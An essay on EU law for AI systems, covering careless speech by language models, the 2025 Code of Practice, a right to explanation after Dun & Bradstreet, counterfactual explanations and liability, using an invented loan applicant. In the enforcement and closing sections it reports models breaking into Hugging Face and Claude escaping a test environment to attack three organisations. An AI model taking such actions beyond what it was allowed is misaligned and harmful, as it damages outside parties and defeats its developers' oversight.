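The immediate harm is that someone believes something false, but the authors are more concerned about the slow damage to shared knowledge as errors spread and later models train on them. They cite the Scots-language Wikipedia, where an American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote most of the entries by replacing English words one at a time. In January 2024, ChatGPT also wrote Scots as if it were English with an accent. They suspect that the Wikipedia entries led to ChatGPT's error, but the example does not prove it. They also acknowledge that nobody can yet fully describe the long-term harm.

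They then looked for an existing duty to tell the truth in EU law and found only limited ones:

| Law | Why it falls short, according to the authors |
|---|---|
| Human rights law | It mainly binds public bodies, and freedom of expression also protects false statements. |
| AI Act | Providers must document models and label output, but a label does not tell readers whether the text is true. |
| Product Liability Directive | It mainly covers injury, property damage and data loss. |
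| AI Liability Directive (a proposal the Commission later withdrew) | Claimants would have had to prove a concrete harm. |
| Digital Services Act | It regulates services that carry or host other people's content, while a language model produces its own. |

Some professions and institutions have stricter duties. Researchers must not fabricate results, for instance, and national laws require archives to keep accurate records. The authors think the rules for archives and libraries could be extended to language models if people come to use the models in the same way.

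They found the most promising precedent in a German case about Google's autocomplete. When users typed the name of a company chairman, Google suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology". In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible, reasoning that its own program had produced the suggestions and that users expect them to have some connection with the person. However, the court required Google to act only after it learned of a violation, and the suggestions had damaged the man's reputation, whereas most careless speech defames nobody.

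### Who decides what is true

Wachter and colleagues propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech. It would apply to providers of general-purpose and specialised language models and of commercial applications built on them. Providers would have to make their models more factually accurate and draw on diverse, representative sources. They would also have to report publicly on how they do this, and involve local people and civil society on contentious topics.

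The duty to tell the truth that Mittelstadt and his co-authors propose for these models concerns how a model's claims are supported and opened to challenge, not whether they match an official list of truths. This is their response to the objection that someone would have to decide what is true, and that neither a company nor a government should have that power over a tool so many people use. They agree that no single body should have it.

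This answer works for part of the duty. A regulator can check whether a cited article exists and supports the claim without ruling on the underlying question. It can also check whether a model expresses more doubt on questions it often gets wrong, although this requires a set of questions with agreed answers. The GDPR would be easy to include because it lists the grounds for processing data.

Representativeness is much harder to judge. To assess an answer about why an empire fell, a regulator would have to decide which schools of thought deserve a mention and how much space each should get. Public consultation might make that choice more legitimate, but a majority could use it to leave out the minority histories that Mittelstadt and his co-authors want to protect. They accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether a given answer is careless speech. A company could hardly know in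 advance how to avoid a fine under such a standard, so the duty would be most workable if it began with citations, summaries and expressions of uncertainty.

### The Code of Practice and the guidelines

Wachter complained in 2024 that providers could keep their risk evaluations to themselves, so authorities would hear from them only after a serious incident. She noted that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could get documentation only by requesting it.

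The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, largely resolves this complaint for the companies that follow it. The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI signed it that summer, while Meta refused. For each model with systemic risk, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on its risk assessment and safety measures, normally by the model's release. In many cases, it must also use independent outside evaluators. However, the AI Office does not have to approve the model, and the public gets at most a summary of the report.

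The Code does less to address bias and careless speech. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over whether to treat them as systemic. In their paper on truth, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had doubted that careless speech would count as a systemic risk, and the Code does not list it.

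Under the Commission's guidelines, also from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself, as a rule of thumb, if the modification takes more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which few customers could afford. Hacker and Holweg would combine a computation threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases a risk. This seems better, because a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards.

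Veale and Quintais (2026), in *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, find possible loopholes in the lower tier for non-commercial, open-source and modified models. They also find significant omissions and misstatements in the Code, some of which could put a company that relies on it at risk of breaking the law.

### The first investigations

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order providers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

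The first cases may concern OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing their replies.

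By October, when Constantin (2026) reported on the case in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers were already disputing whether the Act applied. The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, since both breaches happened during tests. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

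The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that may arise from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, though the companies could reply that they never intended their tests to leave a closed environment. Much may depend on which models they were testing, because the exemption for work before release is harder to invoke for a model already on sale. If the model was unreleased, a broad reading of the exemption would leave the Commission unable to act on an attack that had already harmed outsiders.

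## Explanation, complaints and compensation for affected people

The Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act, but a fine does not help the person an AI system has harmed. In an invented example, Marta asks a bank for a €10,000 loan. She earns €30,000 a year, owes €8,000 and has worked in her job for two years. An automated system scores her application, and the bank turns her down. She could turn to several EU laws, but most would give her less than she might expect.

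### The 2017 dispute over explanation

Marta will want to know why the bank refused her. Before the GDPR took effect in 2018, researchers and journalists often said it would give people in her position a right to an explanation. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that it would not.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi distinguished between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A bank can describe in general, at any time, which data its system uses and what the scores are for. It can explain how an applicant's own data led to a refusal only after it has refused them. They accepted that the GDPR requires the general description, which they called a "right to be informed", but found no binding duty to explain individual decisions.

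Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Where a contract or consent makes such a decision lawful, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A right to an explanation of the decision appears only in Recital 71, and recitals are not binding. The European Parliament had tried to put this right in the binding text, so the negotiators probably left it out on purpose.

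Articles 13 to 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Under Articles 13 and 14, companies give this information around the time they collect the data, usually before any decision exists. But under Article 15 Marta can request it at any time, including after the refusal, so the argument was weaker there. Wachter and colleagues replied that Article 15 uses the same wording as the other two, that "envisaged" consequences are future ones, and that member states had mostly read the GDPR's 1995 predecessor narrowly. They did not welcome this result, fearing the GDPR would be "toothless", and proposed changes to it.

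The legal scholars Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), replied that Articles 13 to 15 do create a right to explanation, whether or not it is called that. The information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is rarely an engineer, and has to let her use her rights. Marta, for example, should be able to tell whether she has a discrimination claim.

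They also attacked the distinction between system and decision. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so a complete explanation of the system also explains every decision. Suppose the bank approves anyone who scores at least 60 on this formula, with income and debt in thousands of euros:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 6 × years in job

Marta scores 60 − 24 + 12 = 48. If she had the formula, she could work out why she was refused. If the bank told her only that it considers income, debt and employment, she would know something about the system but not why she was refused. So the distinction still matters for partial explanations, though Selbst and Powles doubted that a bare list of factors would count as meaningful.

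### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The Court of Justice took up the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved. She had to go to a second court to enforce that decision, and that court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

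The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

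The ruling goes against the 2017 reading of Article 15, because it entitles the customer to learn how the company used her own data, not just how the system works in general. But these rights still mainly concern decisions made without real human involvement, which is the other limit that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi stressed. If an employee of Marta's bank signs off each refusal, the bank might say that a human decided.

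An earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), makes that harder when the score comes from a credit agency. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The agency then owes Marta an explanation even if a bank employee signs the letter. But if the employee seriously weighs the score against other evidence, Marta may have no right to one.

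### What would have had to differ

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed a way to explain decisions without describing the inside of a model. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the applicant to get another result. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000.

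Marta is 12 points short, so any of these changes would have been enough:

- an income of €36,000 instead of €30,000
- debts of €4,000 instead of €8,000
- four years in her job instead of two.

With a complex model, a computer has to search for such changes. If *f* is the model, *x* Marta's data and *y′* the score she needs, it looks for altered data *x′* that make this sum as small as possible:

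λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term is large when the altered application still misses the required score. The second measures how far the altered data are from Marta's real data. The number λ sets the weight of the first term, and the computer raises it until the result is close enough to the target. The distance measure divides the change in each item by how much that item typically varies between people, since €1,000 and one year are not otherwise comparable.

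They wanted companies to give such explanations for all automated decisions, favourable or not, even where a human had some part in them, and acknowledged that this went well beyond the GDPR. The explanations were meant to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. In 2025 the Court of Justice rejected Wachter and Mittelstadt's narrow reading of the law. But it suggested that a company could tell a person how far a change in her data would have altered the result, which is essentially the kind of counterfactual explanation they had proposed.

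Counterfactuals work best as advice, but even then they can mislead. If Marta reaches €36,000 by changing jobs, her years in the job fall to zero and she scores 72 − 24 + 0 = 48, the same as before. Wachter and colleagues saw this problem and suggested calculating changes in income and career together. They also recommended giving several counterfactuals, because the smallest change may not be one the person can make.

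They are less useful for contesting a decision. Marta might learn that a higher income would have been enough, but she would need other people's results to learn that the system rejects women more often than men with the same finances. Such explanations may also take a lot of time and money to produce for a "black box" model and still be only approximate, according to *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI* (2025) on the legal blog Data Protection Report.

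### Article 86 and the credit rules

The AI Act has its own right to explanation in Article 86, and the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, contains another. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes how similar the rights in the three laws are, but they apply in different situations:

| Law | When it applies | What Marta can demand |
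|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A machine decided alone, or the lender drew strongly on an automated score | How the company used her data to reach the result |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender used automated processing to assess her creditworthiness | An explanation, a chance to give her view, and a review of the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The lender based its decision on the output of a high-risk system in a listed field | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

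The Consumer Credit Directive is probably Marta's best option, because it applies even if an employee took part in the decision and entitles her to have the bank review her case. The review may still end in another refusal.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents Article 86 as an addition to the GDPR's rights. It adds little for Marta, because it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A job applicant has more to gain, because recruiters often read a system's ranking before they decide, and credit directives do not cover hiring. But Article 86 does not entitle her to a review, and she may be unable to use it before the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027.

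Before the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, Wachter welcomed Article 86 as a step towards "finally creating a legally binding right to explanation". Now that the GDPR provides one for fully automated decisions, Article 86 is mainly useful for decisions that people and machines make together.

### The conclusions behind a decision

A bank can explain a decision well and still have drawn an unreasonable conclusion. Suppose it had also looked at Marta's online shopping and predicted that she would soon lose her job. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argued that data protection law gives people more control over the data companies collect than over the conclusions companies draw from them. Marta can correct a record of a purchase she never made, but she can hardly correct the prediction, because nobody can yet prove it false.

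Wachter and Mittelstadt's evidence includes two rulings of the Court of Justice. In 2014 the Court held that people applying for Dutch residence permits had no right of access to the legal analysis in their files, because the analysis was not itself personal data. In 2017 it took a broader view and held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, but added that a candidate cannot use data protection law to correct wrong answers after the exam. They concluded that the Court uses this law mainly to check the data that go into an assessment, and leaves the quality of the assessment to other laws.

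They proposed a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an inference that seemed unreasonable. Marta's bank would have to defend both the use of shopping data in lending and the accuracy of its prediction.

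The AI Act provides part of this. It bans a few inferences, such as guessing people's political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data. Providers of high-risk systems must use relevant data and declare how accurate their systems are, so they must partly justify their data and methods. But they report this to authorities and customers, not to Marta, and the Act gives her no right to challenge an inference. For loans, the Consumer Credit Directive goes further. It requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant financial information and bars them from using data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records.

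The proposal is clearest about which data a company may use. An individual would find it harder to contest a prediction's statistical reliability. If 30 per cent of people with Marta's profile fail to repay, the bank's estimate can be sound even though she would have repaid. She could show that the bank had measured badly, but she could not prove that she would have repaid. Somebody would also have to make the hard normative decision of how reliable a prediction must be before a bank can refuse a loan because of it.

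### What a complainant is owed

If Marta thinks the bank's system breaks the AI Act, she can complain to an authority. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not give individuals this right, and the EU's data protection authorities criticised the omission at the time. Parliament got it added during the negotiations, and Wachter calls the new rights "a great step" towards effective recourse.

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if the system never affected them. For a bank, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor. It must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and handle them under its own procedures, but the article does not oblige it to investigate Marta's case, give her a decision or order a remedy.

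The GDPR is stricter than the AI Act. A data protection authority must tell a complainant about the progress and outcome of the complaint, and the complainant can go to court if it has not done so within three months. The AI Act does not give complainants similar rights, though national law may.

Wachter also counts Article 99(10) among the individual rights because it provides for judicial remedies against a market surveillance authority. But Article 99 is about penalties, so paragraph 10 mainly protects a company that wants to contest a fine. Marta would find it hard to use against an authority that did nothing.

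A consumer organisation could do more for her. Such organisations can now enforce the Act through the EU's system of representative actions. They can ask a court to stop an infringement and, where the law provides for it, to order compensation for a whole group. This suits cases in which a system costs thousands of people a few hundred euros each, since few of them would sue alone.

### Who pays for the loss

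Marta borrows the money elsewhere and pays €600 more in interest. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software, but it will not help her. It still creates liability only for death, injury, property damage and data loss, not for discrimination, breaches of privacy or pure economic loss (financial loss that does not follow from physical damage).

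Wachter considers this a serious mismatch because AI systems often cause these kinds of harm. She adds that many victims never find out. Marta knows that the bank refused her, but someone who is never shown an advertisement for a cheap loan does not know there is anything to complain about. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights also found, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), that people often do not know when AI affects them. The Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk system in a listed field helps make a decision about them, but it does not require this for most advertising.

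Wachter's other objection is that victims will struggle to prove their claims. Lawyers usually call product liability "strict" because the victim need not show that the manufacturer was careless, but the victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, though Wachter expects the documents to be too technical for most claimants. She cites figures of 209 to 452 product liability cases a year across the EU. The new directive does more for claimants than she acknowledges, since a court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

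The proposed AI Liability Directive came closer to addressing Marta's problem. It would have helped people sue under national law by giving them access to evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, by presuming that a company's fault had led to the system's output. Wachter still thought it far too weak. Claimants would have had to prove that the output caused their damage, and the directive excluded decisions in which a human took part, so a company could have avoided liability by giving someone a token role. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

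### The case for and against new liability rules

Wachter wants liability law to cover immaterial and purely economic harm. She also proposes either strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, or a full reversal of the burden of proof. She would add bans and compulsory redesign to the audits she already wants, because a large company can treat damages as a cost of doing business.

A self-driving car should not injure anyone, so it makes sense to hold the company strictly liable whenever one does. But a credit-scoring system is supposed to turn some people down, and a bank could hardly compensate everyone it rightly refused. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, would therefore reserve strict liability for high-risk systems that should do no harm at all, such as medical AI. For credit scoring, he proposes that courts presume that the system was defective and caused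 the harm unless the company proves otherwise. This is close to Wachter's alternative of reversing the burden of proof, and it suits Marta's case better than strict liability.

Companies object that more liability would hold back useful products. If a bank had to justify every contested refusal in court, it might stop lending to people with short credit histories, whose behaviour is harder to predict. That would hurt some of the people the rules were meant to protect. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the conservative MEP Axel Voss, disagrees in an article for the think tank CEPA. He argues that 27 different national regimes already deter small companies, and that clear European rules would turn an uncertain risk into one that companies can price. He offers no figures, but the complaint about "digital red tape" that he attributes to industry is no better supported.

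One can also reasonably argue that existing law is enough. EU law already bans discrimination by sex or ethnic origin in services such as loans, and once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company must disprove it. The GDPR provides compensation for financial and non-financial harm if a company breaks its rules. So Marta could probably claim the €600 if the bank had confused her with another customer who never paid her bills.

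She would have a much weaker case if the bank had used correct data and drawn a poor conclusion from it. The GDPR does not clearly forbid that, and the Product Liability Directive does not cover her loss. Discrimination law would help only if she could find evidence of unequal treatment, which a single applicant rarely has. Existing law deals reasonably well with wrong data and provable discrimination, but not with the unreasonable inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt described in 2019.

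Calls for new rules returned in autumn 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had attacked outside organisations during tests. Several MEPs, including Brando Benifei and Kim van Sparrentak, said the incidents had exposed gaps in the law, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks (interviewed in Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has insisted that the AI Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents. A liability law written in response to these attacks might compensate a company hacked by an AI agent but still leave Marta to pay her €600.
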